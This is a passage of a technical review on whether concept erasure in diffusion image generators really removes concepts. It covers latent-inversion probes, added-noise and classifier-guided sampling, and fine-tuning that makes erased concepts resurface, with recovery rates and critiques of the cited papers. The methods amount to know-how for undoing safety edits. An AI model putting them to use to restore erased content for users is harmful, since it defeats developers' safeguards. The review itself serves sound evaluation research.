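| Method | Van Gogh (%) | Church (%) | Garbage truck (%) | Parachute (%) | Tench (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FMN | 70 | 92 | 90 | 94 | 82 |
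| SPM | 74 | 90 | 86 | 92 | 78 |
| ESD | 60 | 90 | 74 | 84 | 64 |
| AdvUnlearn | 68 | 92 | 80 | 88 | 80 |
| STEREO | 46 | 78 | 66 | 80 | 66 |

The comparison has no row for the unedited model, but FMN and SPM can roughly stand in for it on objects, since an automated prompt search brought churches back in 98% and 94% of cases, respectively. By that standard, AdvUnlearn's 92% is a full recovery, although the same prompt search recovered churches from it in only 8% of cases. STEREO does somewhat better than the others, as it did in the completion test, but 78% is still a poor result for a model that is supposed to have lost churches.

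Xiang and colleagues also compared the probe with a search for learned embeddings. On tench, the learned embeddings recovered 40% from ESD and 2% from STEREO, while TINA+ recovered 64% and 66%. The penalty seems to reduce recovery only slightly on real models, since *TINA* (2026), the earlier version without the penalty, reached 70% on tench with ESD.

The result also extends beyond U-Nets. The researchers used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, a transformer-based generator. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes, but TINA+ recovered them from 42 of 50 pictures.

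Passing the random-network check makes TINA+ more convincing than ordinary inversion, but the check is lenient because a random network can't draw anything, while an edited model can still draw barns, towers and stained glass. A model trained on everything except churches would be a much harder comparison, because it might rebuild a church from a latent that already contains most of the image. The penalty, like the likelihood score in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, depends only on the latent's overall length, so it rules out faded copies but can't detect a picture hidden in noise of the right strength.

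## Changes to the sampling process

Inversion changes the noise that sampling starts from. A tester can also keep the random starting noise and the standard prompt, and change the procedure that turns noise into a picture. The edited weights only predict noise. The sampling program sets the number of steps, the strength of guidance, and whether fresh noise is added along the way. Different settings produce different pictures from the same weights and prompt, so an edit that suppresses churches under some settings may not suppress them under others.

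An erasure score therefore applies to a model and a sampler together. Keeping the sampler fixed is a sensible way to rank erasure methods, but people who run the weights on their own computers choose their own sampler, often from a menu, and may do so without trying to recover the erased concept.

### The random term in DDIM

The DDIM sampler used for inversion adds no noise of its own, but it is a special case of a more general update with three terms:

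$$z_{t-1} = \underbrace{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0}_{\text{estimated clean latent}} + \underbrace{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)}_{\text{predicted noise}} + \underbrace{\sigma_t\,\xi_t}_{\text{fresh noise}}$$

The first term is the sampler's current estimate of the finished latent, scaled for the step. The second adds back some of the noise the network just predicted. The third adds new random noise $\xi_t$, scaled by $\sigma_t$.

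Because $\sigma_t^2$ is subtracted under the square root, the variances of the last two terms add up to $1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, the noise variance the network was trained on at step $t-1$. The sampler can therefore replace predicted noise with fresh noise without making the latent noisier overall.

A parameter $\eta$ controls how much it replaces (this is the standard symbol, and has nothing to do with ESD's erasure strength):

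$$\sigma_t = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\sqrt{1-\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}}$$

The parameter $\eta$ usually ranges from 0 to 1. At $\eta = 0$, the sampler adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise determines the picture. At $\eta = 1$, the update matches DDPM, the original sampler for diffusion models, which adds randomness at every step.

Fresh noise could affect erasure because it partly overwrites what the sampler has already produced. It can also move the latent into regions that the edit's training didn't cover, where the network may still respond to "church" as it did before the edit.

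### Adding more noise than usual

The noise-based probe of Lu and colleagues raises $\eta$ above 1 and leaves the prompt alone. This creates a problem in the second term. With enough fresh noise, the quantity under the square root becomes negative, and the sampler can't continue. The danger is greatest near the end of sampling, where $1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ is small. The researchers get round it with an absolute value. If $\sigma_t$ now stands for the size of the random term at $\eta = 1$, their update is

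$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{\left|1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\eta\,\sigma_t^2\right|}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) + \eta\,\sigma_t\,\xi_t$$

The absolute value lets the calculation continue, but the noise no longer balances. The fresh noise adds variance $\eta^2\sigma_t^2$, while only $\eta\sigma_t^2$ is subtracted under the root. Even when the quantity under the root is positive, the latent ends up with $\eta(\eta-1)\sigma_t^2$ more noise variance than the network was trained to handle. Some of that excess probably remains in the final image, which would fit the researchers' observation that values of $\eta$ above 1.85 gave overly noisy images.

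The probe combines six evenly spaced values of $\eta$ from 1.0 to 1.85 with four multipliers between 1.00 and 1.04 on the added noise, giving 24 images per prompt. Only the image that CLIP rates most similar to the prompt counts towards the result. The probe requires control of the sampler but no training or gradients.

With the target's name as the prompt, the method recovered the target in 30.7% of cases for ESD-x, 27.7% for ESD-u and 21.9% for UCE. The rates were lower for RECE (13.0%) and task vectors (11.0%), and lowest for gradient ascent (2.7%) and STEREO (1.1%).

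The probe does well for something this simple. It recovers more than the automated prompt search from four of the seven methods, and from ESD-u it recovers nearly as much as Textual Inversion does (31.8%). It also recovers more than Textual Inversion from task vectors (11.0% to 6.2%), but it can't replace learned embeddings because it recovers far less from UCE than the 71.2% they reach.

The CLIP scores overstate the probe's strength. On UCE, the selected images average 30.65, almost the same as the 30.7 for learned embeddings, yet the classifier finds the target in them less than a third as often. The classification figures are a better measure because the images were selected using CLIP, which partly explains their high CLIP scores.

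### How much ordinary randomness contributes

The preprint's appendix also reports results for two ordinary samplers, DDIM at $\eta = 1$ and DDPM. The table compares their target accuracy with the scores from the usual test. The preprint describes DDIM at $\eta = 0$ as the standard sampler for these models.

| Sampler | ESD-u (%) | ESD-x (%) | UCE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual test | 1.0 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
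| DDIM, $\eta = 1$ | 13.77 | 20.62 | 18.31 |
| DDPM | 13.00 | 20.38 | 16.85 |
| Noise-based probe | 27.70 | 30.70 | 21.90 |

The appendix calls DDIM at $\eta = 1$ deterministic, which must be a mistake. DDIM at that setting is as random as DDPM, and the rows for the two samplers are nearly identical.

At first glance, the middle rows are more worrying than the last one. They suggest that an ESD-u model will produce the target thirteen times as often as the usual test indicates if a user simply picks a common random sampler. For UCE, ordinary randomness would account for most of the noise-based probe's effect, and the extra noise would add only a few points.

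That reading depends on whether the ordinary samplers also had several tries per prompt. The preprint describes the 24-image search and the selection by CLIP only for the noise-based probe, and the ordinary samplers have no range of settings to search. They therefore probably generated one image per prompt, but the preprint doesn't state this.

If UCE drew the target in about 17% of single images, 24 independent tries would almost always include at least one success, and CLIP should usually find it, yet the probe reached only 21.9%. Perhaps a few concepts come back nearly every time and the others hardly ever do, which would fit the large differences between classes in the original ESD results. Or the 24 tries may share their starting noise and so tend to succeed or fail together. If neither is true, the ordinary rows may also include some selection, and repeated tries could then account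 for much of their rise over the usual test.

The averages may also cover different concepts. All six figures for the ordinary samplers equal a whole number divided by 13, to two decimal places, as they would if they were averages of whole percentages over all thirteen concepts. But the image classifier recognises only the ten objects, and the stated protocol leaves the art styles out of the accuracy average. If the three styles went into the appendix figures as zeros, the ordinary rates for objects alone would be 1.3 times as high, or about 17–18% for ESD-u, 27% for ESD-x and 22–24% for UCE. UCE's DDPM figure would become 21.9%, the same as the noise-based probe's.

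This is an inference from the decimals, and the match for UCE could be a coincidence. But if the inference is right, the only large gain that clearly remains is ESD-u's, from about 17% to 27.7%. For the other two methods, the table is little evidence that unusual amounts of noise work much better than ordinary amounts. Running each sampler once per prompt, on the same ten objects and with the same starting noise, would settle both questions and take very little compute.

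### The proof sketch

The preprint also offers a theoretical argument that added noise can bring a concept back. It treats sampling as a continuous process,

$$dz = f(z, t)\,dt + \eta\,dW_t$$

where $f$ is the movement that the network's predictions produce and $W_t$ is Brownian motion, the continuous version of adding a little random noise at every step. The argument assumes that, for some latents associated with churches, the edited model's predictions still contain a weak trace of the concept.

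According to the argument, the edited model avoids those latents when $\eta = 0$, so the probability of a church is zero. When $\eta > 0$, the process can stray from its deterministic path, and a theorem by Stroock and Varadhan about the paths open to such a process gives it a positive probability of coming near those latents. From there, the remaining trace gives it some chance of finishing the church, so the probability of drawing a church is greater than zero.

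This argument is circular as evidence of residual knowledge, because it assumes that traces of the concept remain, which is what the probe is supposed to test.

The conclusion is also too weak to be useful, because a probability of one in a trillion satisfies it as well as a probability of 30%. Brownian motion pushes the latent in every direction, so the process has some chance of passing near any latent, whatever the network has learned. A generator trained only on photographs of cats would have a positive but negligible probability of producing a church, and so would a model from which an edit had removed churches completely.

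Deterministic sampling can also produce the target, so the supposed contrast with it is weak too. Setting $\eta$ to zero removes the fresh noise, but the starting noise is still random. UCE produced the target in 4.4% of images on the usual test, and the inversion probes found many starting points from which a deterministic sampler draws a church. The relevant difference is how often each sampler produces the target.

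The evidence therefore has to come from the measured rates. Gradient ascent and STEREO scored only 2.7% and 1.1% in the same 24-image search as the others, so the search evidently doesn't produce churches and French horns from just any edited model. However, both of these models are also worse at drawing concepts that nobody erased.

If ESD-x's edit worked exactly as its equations intend, the word "tench" would push the latent away from tenches everywhere. Noise might weaken that push, but it wouldn't pull the latent towards a tench, and without such a pull the model would rarely draw one even in 24 tries. ESD-x's rate of 30.7% over ten such objects suggests that an erased object's name still draws the sampler towards that object in parts of the latent space that the edit's training didn't reach. Lu and colleagues similarly conclude that these models still encode the concept and guide away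 from it only weakly.

### Steering with a classifier

The NeurIPS version of the study adds a probe that uses a small classifier to steer sampling towards the erased concept, unlike random noise, which has no particular direction.

The reason for trying this goes back to the two factors in Bayes' rule. In terms of gradients, a prompted model moves the latent according to

$$\nabla_z \log p(z \mid c) = \nabla_z \log p(z) + \nabla_z \log p(c \mid z)$$

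Avoidance damages only the second term, so a model that avoids churches should start drawing them again if a tester supplies a working replacement for that term. If the concept has been removed, better guidance helps little because the model can no longer draw churches.

The classifier has to work on half-finished latents, which are mostly noise for much of the process. An ordinary image classifier would be a poor guide here. Väth reports in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-Robust Classifiers* that classifiers not trained on noisy inputs lose a lot of accuracy on them and give unstable gradients. Lu and colleagues therefore train theirs on noisy latents and give it the timestep of each one. Each training batch includes seven noisy versions of its examples, with the choice of timesteps weighted towards high noise. They train for 70 epochs and keep the version with the lowest loss on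 held-out data.

During sampling, the classifier takes the current latent and outputs a number $f(z_t, t)$. A sigmoid function turns it into a probability $p_t$ that the latent contains the target. The loss is the binary cross-entropy for the answer "yes", and its gradient with respect to the latent is

$$g_t = \nabla_{z_t}\left[-\log p_t\right] = -(1 - p_t)\,\nabla_{z_t} f(z_t, t)$$

The sampler then moves the latent in the direction that lowers this loss:

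$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - s\,\nu_t\,g_t$$

Here $s$ is the guidance strength and $\nu_t$ is the current noise level, so the classifier can move the latent furthest early on, when the layout of the picture is not yet fixed. The factor $1 - p_t$ weakens the push as the classifier's probability that a church is present rises. The gradient passes through the classifier only, so each step takes much less compute than a step of Textual Inversion.

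The probe searches 24 guidance strengths, and the researchers also ran it together with the noise-based probe. A third-party summary of the published paper by Lu and colleagues gives the following target accuracies, without a classifier-guided result for ESD-u:

| Method | Noise alone (%) | Classifier alone (%) | Classifier and noise (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 21.9 | 45.6 | 75.6 |
| ESD-x | 30.7 | 47.8 | 73.3 |
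| RECE | 13.0 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Task vectors | 11.0 | 30.2 | 35.1 |
| STEREO | 1.1 | 5.8 | 20.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

For UCE and ESD-x, the combined probe brings the target back slightly more often than learned embeddings do, and about as often as these models draw concepts that nobody erased (75.0% and 71.3%). The comparison with unerased concepts somewhat favors the probe, because those control figures come from ordinary sampling, without a search over settings. Still, rates this high are hard to reconcile with either edit having removed much. They fit the prediction for avoidance, in which the model can still draw churches but the prompt no longer guides it to do so.

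The result for task vectors is more surprising. The method had seemed like one of the more thorough edits because learned embeddings and completion each recovered the target in at most about 6% of images. Classifier guidance recovers it in 30.2%. The inpainting probe had already suggested this weakness, but the classifier result is better evidence because the tester doesn't supply most of the picture. The tester does supply a network that can recognize the target, and how much of the recovered image comes from that network is a separate question.

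With STEREO, each change to the sampler has little effect alone, but together they produce a rate of 20.3%, close to the 21.2% from completion after ten steps. Perhaps STEREO's training against adversarial prompts blocked most ways to recover the concept through text but left some that work only by changing the latent directly.

RECE shows the opposite pattern. The combined probe recovers 36.7%, compared with 58.2% for learned embeddings, so a tester who used only the sampling probes would have considerably overestimated how thoroughly RECE erases concepts.

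Only gradient ascent stays low throughout, as the theory predicts for a method that lowers $p(z)$. The result would be more convincing if someone had shown that steering the same damaged model towards a golf ball produces one.

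## Fine-tuning after erasure

The probes so far leave the edited weights unchanged, but people who download an image generator often change them. They fine-tune the model by continuing its training on a small set of pictures, so that it learns a product, a character or a house style. Two common methods are LoRA, which freezes the existing weights and trains a small set of additional ones, and DreamBooth, which trains the network to connect a rare word with a few pictures of one subject. Unlike a learned embedding, both change how the network processes its input. An erasure in a released model may therefore have to survive training that its developer doesn't control.

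If a model can generate churches again after fine-tuning, the significance of that result depends on the training pictures. Photographs of churches can teach the model the concept again, and photographs of castles and bell towers might teach it some of the parts. Photographs of lobsters teach it almost nothing about churches, so if churches return after training on those, the ability must come largely from what the weights already held.

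### Training on the target

Liu and Zhang fine-tuned ESD and UCE versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 towards ten erased objects. They ran DreamBooth for 500 steps on a small set of target images. They also ran about 200 steps of a reversed form of ESD, which trains the model's prediction for the target's name towards

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c^*, t) + \gamma\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right]$$

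where $c$ might be "a photo of a church" and $c^*$ a broader prompt such as "a photo of a building". The strength $\gamma$ is positive, where ESD would subtract. Average classification accuracy on the ten objects was:

| Stage | ESD (%) | UCE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| After erasure | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| After DreamBooth | 47.0 | 58.3 |
| After reversed ESD | 76.7 | 48.8 |

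Each fine-tuning run took under seven minutes on one consumer graphics card, but the researchers measured this when the erased concept was cassette players, which even the unedited model draws only 6.75% of the time when prompted.

How to interpret the 76.7%, which looks like a complete recovery, depends on which model supplies the predictions on the right of the formula. If the edited model supplies them, the bracketed difference should point away from churches after ESD, so amplifying it should make churches even rarer. If the unedited model does, the procedure copies the concept back from a network that never lost it. The paper's notation suggests the unedited model, but a later passage describes the signal as coming from within the edited one.

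The DreamBooth results are also hard to interpret as a measure of what survived erasure. For UCE, chain saws reached 98.5%, well above the unedited model's 77.25%, so the training images evidently added something. Golf balls fell from 68.5% to 15.0%, so training on golf balls made the model draw fewer of them. Among the styles, Caravaggio's CLIP score rose to 0.971 after DreamBooth, although the unedited model scored 0.226 and well-matched captions usually score around 0.3. The 0.971 probably measures something other than image-text similarity.

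### Training on other images

*Unstable Unlearning* (Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term *concept resurgence* for the return of an erased concept after fine-tuning that was not intended to restore it. The paper tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (ESD, UCE, MACE, SDD, EraseDiff, SalUn and SHS) and a smaller selection of them on version 2.1. SalUn and SHS first identify the weights most involved in the target concept, then retrain those weights.

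After each erasure, they fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on images from the same broad domain that excluded the targets. A model that had lost 100 celebrities trained on 250 pictures of ten others, and a model that had lost Iron Man trained on other fictional characters. In the object test, the targets were automobiles, ships and birds, and the training pictures showed things like trout, roses, lobsters and oak trees. The table gives the rate at which version 1.4 produced the erased concepts before and after this training:

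| Method | Celebrities (%) | Iron Man (%) | Three objects (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 0.0 → 35.5 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0.0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.3 → 3.0 |

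The object results are the most striking, because a lobster has little to do with a ship. EraseDiff had reduced the three objects to 0.2%, but the extra training brought them back to 99.5%. The celebrity test is closer to training on related images, since faces have much in common. The researchers describe a modest return for MACE on all their tasks, but the figure for objects falls slightly in their table.

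The researchers generated the training pictures but don't name the generator in the appendix on training data. If it was the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, training on its output could move the edited weights back towards those of the original model, whatever the pictures showed.

George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, avoided that problem by generating their training images with Stable Diffusion 3. They fine-tuned edited versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ten concepts in sequence, with 50 images and eight passes through them for each. For the golf ball, the ten ran from golf clubs and golf tees to yoga mats and piano keyboards. A classifier screened out any picture that contained a golf ball. These are some of the detection rates that *The Illusion of Unlearning* reports, where the unedited model scores 98% on both targets:

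| Method | Golf ball, before (%) | After 4 concepts (%) | After 10 concepts (%) | Van Gogh, before (%) | After 10 concepts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD-u | 0 | 34 | 54 | 8 | 44 |
| SalUn | 0 | 35 | 46 | 15 | 70 |
| UCE | 1 | 1 | 11 | 31 | 53 |
| Receler | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 13 |

The study counts a concept as revived when the classifier detects it in at least 30% of images and the CLIP score is within 0.02 of the unedited model's. By that rule, UCE and Receler are "robust" on golf balls, even though UCE's detection rate rose from 1% to 11%.

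The researchers say that concepts return even after training on general or unrelated prompts, but these sequential figures can't establish that. The supplement gives contradictory accounts of the training order, describing it once as increasing similarity to the target and once as increasing distance from it. If the closest concepts came first, ESD-u's 34% followed training on golf clubs, tees and driving ranges, which may teach a model a lot about the settings where golf balls appear. The object test by Suriyakumar and colleagues is better evidence on unrelated images, despite the doubt about its generator.

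### Why the training images affect the strength of the evidence

When an erased concept returns after fine-tuning on pictures of it, the model may have kept the knowledge in its edited weights or learned it again from the new pictures. Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures, screened to exclude the concept, largely rules out relearning. If a model with ships erased can draw a ship after training on lobsters, it must already have had most of what it needed, and the training can only have made that usable again.

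An experiment on image classifiers supports this reasoning. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made classifiers forget particular training examples, then fine-tuned them only on examples they were supposed to keep. Accuracy on the forgotten examples rose from around 50% to nearly 100%, while a classifier trained from scratch without those examples stayed at 50%. None of the three image-generator studies includes such a control, and a generator, unlike a classifier, might assemble a missing object from parts.

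An edit that survives fine-tuning on unrelated images hasn't necessarily removed anything. In the tests by Suriyakumar and colleagues, UCE's results barely changed after such fine-tuning, yet learned embeddings bring its erased concepts back most of the time. A plausible reason is that UCE gives "church" nearly the same keys and values as its guide concept, and training on pictures of lobsters does nothing to separate the two again.

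### A small change that later training can undo

The usual explanation for resurgence is that the edit is small compared with the training that produced the model. The model's ability to draw churches may be nearly intact, with a small correction that keeps the word "church" from triggering it. Fine-tuning changes the weights again, and if it happens to cancel part of the correction, the model starts drawing churches again.

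For a single training step of size $\tau$, the effect on churches is roughly

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{church}} \approx -\tau\, \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}} \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{church}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{FT}}$ is the loss on the fine-tuning images and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{church}}$ is the loss on captioned pictures of churches. When the two gradients point in similar directions, every step that improves the model's images of lobsters also improves its images of churches. Some similarity is likely, since both tasks use the same layers to turn captions into edges, textures and layouts.

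Suriyakumar and colleagues try to prove something stronger. In a simplified model where the network is a single matrix $W$, they let $\mathcal{C}$ be the subspace that holds the erased concept and $\mathcal{S}$ the subspace that the fine-tuning gradients span. They then bound the part of the gradient that falls in $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\lVert P_{\mathcal{C}} \nabla_W \mathcal{L}_t \rVert_F \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(P_{\mathcal{S}} P_{\mathcal{C}} P_{\mathcal{S}})}$$

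The $P$s are projections onto the subspaces, and $\alpha_t$ comes from the noise schedule. The researchers conclude that any overlap between the subspaces makes some resurgence inevitable.

The bound doesn't support that. If $\mathcal{S}$ is smaller than the whole space, any vector perpendicular to it gives the matrix an eigenvalue of zero, so the right-hand side is zero and the bound is uninformative. Even if we consider only directions inside $\mathcal{S}$, the smallest eigenvalue is positive only when every such direction overlaps with $\mathcal{C}$. Movement in $\mathcal{C}$ also doesn't necessarily mean that churches return. If the new pictures contain nothing in those directions, the best linear model learns to remove whatever is there as noise.

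Experiments give better support for the idea of a shallow correction, though neither of the two results here comes from an image generator. In the classifier study, the methods that best resisted relearning had moved the weights furthest from the original model. *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, a study of models with a final classifying layer, attributes much of the apparent forgetting to a mismatch between that layer and features that survive underneath it.

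### What made a concept more or less likely to return

Among the generators, the type of edit made the largest difference. UCE's closed-form edit held up much better than the trained edits, and MACE, which combines the two approaches, fell in between. UCE also faced a harder test, because Suriyakumar and colleagues fine-tuned all of its weights after LoRA training produced no resurgence of the erased concept.

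Even a very small amount of fine-tuning can make an erased concept resurface. In a MACE model with ten celebrities erased, 20 training steps were enough for some resurgence. Erasing more concepts at once made resurgence clearly worse for ESD but not for the other six methods.

The choice of which layers to edit has a less obvious effect. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) reran the ten-concept test in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. Golf balls returned at the first fine-tuning checkpoint in the model erased with ESD-u, but only at the fourth with ESD-x. Van Gogh's style returned at the sixth checkpoint with ESD-u and never with ESD-x. In tests with learned embeddings, though, ESD-u had held up better than ESD-x. The researchers suggest that ordinary fine-tuning updates the same layers that ESD-u edits and so directly reverses its changes.

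They also argue that styles come back more slowly than objects because a style is spread across more of the network. Their ESD-u results fit this, but in George and colleagues' test of SalUn, Van Gogh's style came back after fine-tuning on one concept, while golf balls came back after three.

Implementation may matter as much as any of this, since two groups used UCE to edit Stable Diffusion 1.4 and got opposite results. George and colleagues found that it erased golf balls, which stayed out after fine-tuning, but that it had not properly erased Van Gogh to begin with. Aladawi and colleagues found golf balls in 80% of images before any fine-tuning, but their erasure of Van Gogh lasted.

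### Erasure designed to survive fine-tuning

One approach is to rehearse the fine-tuning in advance. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, repeatedly simulate a few steps of training on the target, which turn the current weights $\theta$ into $\theta_{\text{FT}}$. They then adjust $\theta$ to minimise

$$-\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{FT}}; \text{target}) - \zeta\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\text{FT}}; \text{retained}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta; \text{retained})\right]$$

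alongside the ordinary erasure loss. The first term makes the target hard to relearn. The second, weighted by $\zeta$, makes the model get worse at related concepts it was meant to keep if someone tries. That damage is deliberate, and it is also the main cost. Someone who fine-tunes such a model on wedding photographs, with no interest in restoring churches, might find that its towers and arches have deteriorated.

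Aladawi and colleagues' 2026 method, PGU, costs much less. They put it at about six minutes and 12 GB of graphics memory, compared with about two hours and over 40 GB for meta-unlearning. It takes a model that already has an erasure and runs prompts for visually similar concepts through it, such as ping-pong balls, pearls and eggs for a golf ball. At each layer, it finds the main directions in the resulting activations and builds a projection $P$ onto them. It then trains for another 100 steps, removing those directions from every gradient $G$:

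$$G \leftarrow G - GP$$

For ESD-u with Van Gogh erased, PGU lowered the peak detection rate during later fine-tuning from 71.4% to 28.6%. The researchers call that complete protection, but 28.6% is only just below the 30% threshold for revival. PGU delayed the return of golf balls in ESD-u from the first checkpoint to the fourth, or only to the second when tennis balls and footballs were the similar concepts. It had no effect on golf balls in ESD-x at any setting, and it can't repair an erasure that failed from the start.

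Aladawi and colleagues also write that the projection guarantees that later fine-tuning "cannot undo" the erasure, but their golf ball results contradict this. The guarantee also doesn't follow from the method, because the published algorithm projects only the gradients of its own 100 steps, and whoever fine-tunes the model afterwards will use ordinary gradients. Instead, the projection protects the model's output on ping-pong balls and pearls while the hardening runs.

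Some of the benefit may come from the 100 extra steps of ESD training. When the projection removed few directions, Van Gogh returned at the eighth checkpoint instead of the sixth. Van Gogh did not return at intermediate settings, but did at the most aggressive one, again at the eighth checkpoint. Erasure of golf balls worked best at the most aggressive setting, so a developer would need to test each erased concept to find the right strength or accept the suggested default. With the default, golf balls return in ESD-u one checkpoint sooner.

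## What a recovered or missing image proves

If an edited model draws a church, it may have kept the concept, or the tester's input may have supplied most of the church. If the test finds no church, the model may have lost the concept, but the probe may also have failed, the detector may have missed a church, or the tester may have generated too few images.

### How much of the church the tester supplied

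A standard prompt gives the model only the concept's name. Stronger probes also give it information about the concept, mostly taken from pictures. The best control is to run the same probe on a similar model that was never trained on the concept. If the erased concept is churches and this control model draws them as often as the erased model does, the probe is probably supplying them. Training a control model takes a lot of compute, so the table lists a check for each probe that needs less.

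| Probe | What the tester supplies | Cheaper check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned embedding | 768 numbers fitted to pictures of the target | Search for an object newer than the model's training data |
| Masked centre | Most of a picture of the target | Run the detector with the gap left grey |
| Completion | A latent that the original model began | Decode the latent's estimated clean image and run the detector on that |
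| Latent inversion | Noise computed from a whole picture of the target | Run the probe on a network with random weights |
| Outside classifier | A direction towards the target at every step | Steer the original model towards an object newer than its training data |
| Fine-tuning on examples | Pictures of the target, and new weights fitted to them | Fine-tune on unrelated pictures |

People use Textual Inversion to make pictures of their own dogs and mugs, so it would often succeed with an object newer than the training data. The search presumably builds the mug from things the model can already draw, and it might build a church from towers and arches in the same way. A recovered church is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the model has kept the erased concept.

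The inpainting probe depends heavily on its missing control. The mask that Lu and colleagues used measures 225 by 225 pixels in a picture of 512 by 512, so 81% of the church stays visible. The accuracies on the whole picture, 61.7% to 69.1% for the edited models and 77.7% for the unedited one, therefore mean little without the rate $f$ at which the classifier finds the target when the gap is grey. The share of the possible improvement that a model with accuracy $a$ achieves is then

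$$\frac{a - f}{77.7 - f}$$

If $f$ were 60%, gradient ascent's accuracy of 61.7% would represent 10% of the possible improvement over $f$, and UCE's 69.1% would represent about half. If $f$ were 30%, the same accuracies would represent 66% and 82%. The published accuracies could therefore come from a model that adds almost nothing or from one that achieves most of the possible improvement.

Scoring only the filled area, as the researchers did with CLIP, avoids this problem, but even a model that never trained on churches could continue a stone wall. The edited models come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the appendix describes the inpainting pipeline as based on version 1.5 and doesn't explain how the two were combined.

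Lu and colleagues publish pictures of what the half-finished latents in the completion probe already contain. Running the classifier on those pictures would give a baseline for the completion scores too.

### A model that trained only on photographs

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a model that can serve as a never-trained baseline for art styles, although they built it to find out how much art a generator needs in its training data to imitate an artist. The model follows the architecture of Stable Diffusion 1.4 but was trained on photographs. They removed images whose captions mentioned art or whose CLIP similarity to art terms was high, which left 9.11 million. They also replaced the CLIP text encoder with BERT, which was trained only on text, because CLIP may have picked up visual knowledge of art.

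They then taught the model each artist's style by training a LoRA adapter for 1,000 steps on 9 to 50 paintings. In a user study, 76.2% of participants preferred the style of the results to that of the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated when prompted with the artist's name.

A further comparison covers five artists and adds two methods that need no training. StyleAligned and StyleID each take one reference picture and transfer its style while the model is sampling. The scores measure how similar the output is to the artist's work:

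| Method | Photo-only model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adapter trained on paintings | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| StyleAligned | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| StyleID | 0.11 | 0.29 |

The adapter works at least as well on the model that had never trained on paintings. Fine-tuning on examples therefore can't distinguish a model that knows a style from one that doesn't, at least when the tester looks only at the final pictures. This weakens the DreamBooth recoveries that Liu and Zhang reported after 500 steps of training on the target as evidence that the concept survived erasure. Measuring how many steps each model needs might still distinguish the two.

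The methods without training do distinguish between the models. As with the visual probes, the tester supplies a picture and doesn't change the weights, and on the photo-only model the picture wasn't enough. But these methods transfer a style to new content, while inversion starts from noise that encodes the entire picture, so the result may not carry over to inversion. Ren and colleagues also caution that the comparison isn't entirely equal, since the adapter had about 15 paintings per artist and the other methods had one.

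The most relevant result for concept erasure is a short check in the appendix. The researchers ran Textual Inversion on Van Gogh's paintings, and it produced his style in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not in the photo-only model. This suggests that a learned embedding of 768 numbers can't supply a painting style to a model with no knowledge of painting. The result supports treating learned embeddings as evidence of what a model kept.

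The test covers only one style, though, and the evidence is a figure with no recovery rate. The photo-only model also differs from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in its text encoder and training data (9 million images compared with 600 million), and either difference could make the search fail. Running the same search for something the model did learn from photographs would help rule out those explanations.

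The photo-only baseline is also stricter than an erasure test needs. A model trained on everything except Van Gogh would still have learned the styles of Munch and Monet, and Textual Inversion might get quite close to Van Gogh by combining them. The photo-only model has no painters' styles to combine, so it probably makes the probe look more trustworthy than it is. For objects such as churches, the check is even less informative, because photographs of other buildings contain most of a church's parts.

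None of the main probe studies used a never-trained generator. The random network that Xiang and colleagues used comes closest, and it showed that ordinary inversion can produce false recoveries. They also point out that inversion without text can make the opposite error, failing to recover the target faithfully even from the unedited model. They therefore describe a failed recovery as no knowledge detected *under this probe*, which is about all it can show.

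### What each detector counts as a church

An image classifier assigns labels from a fixed list. If a picture shows a small church behind a large barn, the classifier's top label may well be "barn", so the picture counts as a successful erasure. An object detector such as GroundingDINO would probably find the church, and the same picture would then count as a failure. The correct result depends on whether the edit was supposed to remove churches from backgrounds.

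The scoring rule affects the result even when the classifier stays the same. Bui and colleagues score each image by the classifier's top label and again by its top five. The top label was the target in at most 4.5% of the images from any earlier method they tested, while the top five included it in up to 11.1%. The gap was larger for control concepts, where the best earlier method scored 55.2% with the top label and 79.9% with the top five.

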